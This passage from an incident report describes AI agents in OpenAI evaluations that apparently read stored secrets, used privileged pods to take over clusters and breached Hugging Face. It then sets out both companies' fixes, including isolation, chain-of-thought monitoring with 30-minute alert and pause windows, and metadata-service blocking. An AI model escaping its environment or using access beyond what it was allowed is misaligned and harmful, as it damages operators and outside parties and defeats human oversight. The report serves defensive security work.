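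OpenAI is more cautious in its version, where it describes the rotated credentials as a sign that the incidents might be connected. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation, which made the evidence for a connection much stronger.

The match depended on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had replaced and why. If the stolen credentials had expired without anyone recording the theft, OpenAI would have found two expired credentials and learned much less. An operator should therefore record suspected thefts, including credential identifiers, even when expiry has ended the immediate danger.

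### Changes that the companies announced

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads after the second alert and removed Artifactory from the affected research platform after the third. Its longer-term plan relies mainly on isolation. High-risk workloads must run in separate virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access, and independent controls should prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. The published plan sets no new maximum lifetime for credentials.

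OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of identity and access systems, networks and individual machines. It plans to add decoys and automated tests of its controls. New tools should let responders stop evaluations by workload, agent or task, and a new response plan will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a pause.

Another change is wider monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the alert would have come at about 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. That delay would still be far too long to stop an agent that can gain control of two clusters in a second.

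OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, as the response on 27 June illustrates.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and rotated credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which addresses the weekend delay. Its clusters now have stricter admission controls, the rules that Kubernetes applies before it accepts a new pod. Depending on how they are configured, these controls could block the kind of privileged pod that agents used to take over nodes.

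According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked pods throughout the cluster from reaching the cloud metadata service. An agent that takes over a worker should then be unable to collect the node's credentials there, however long they last.
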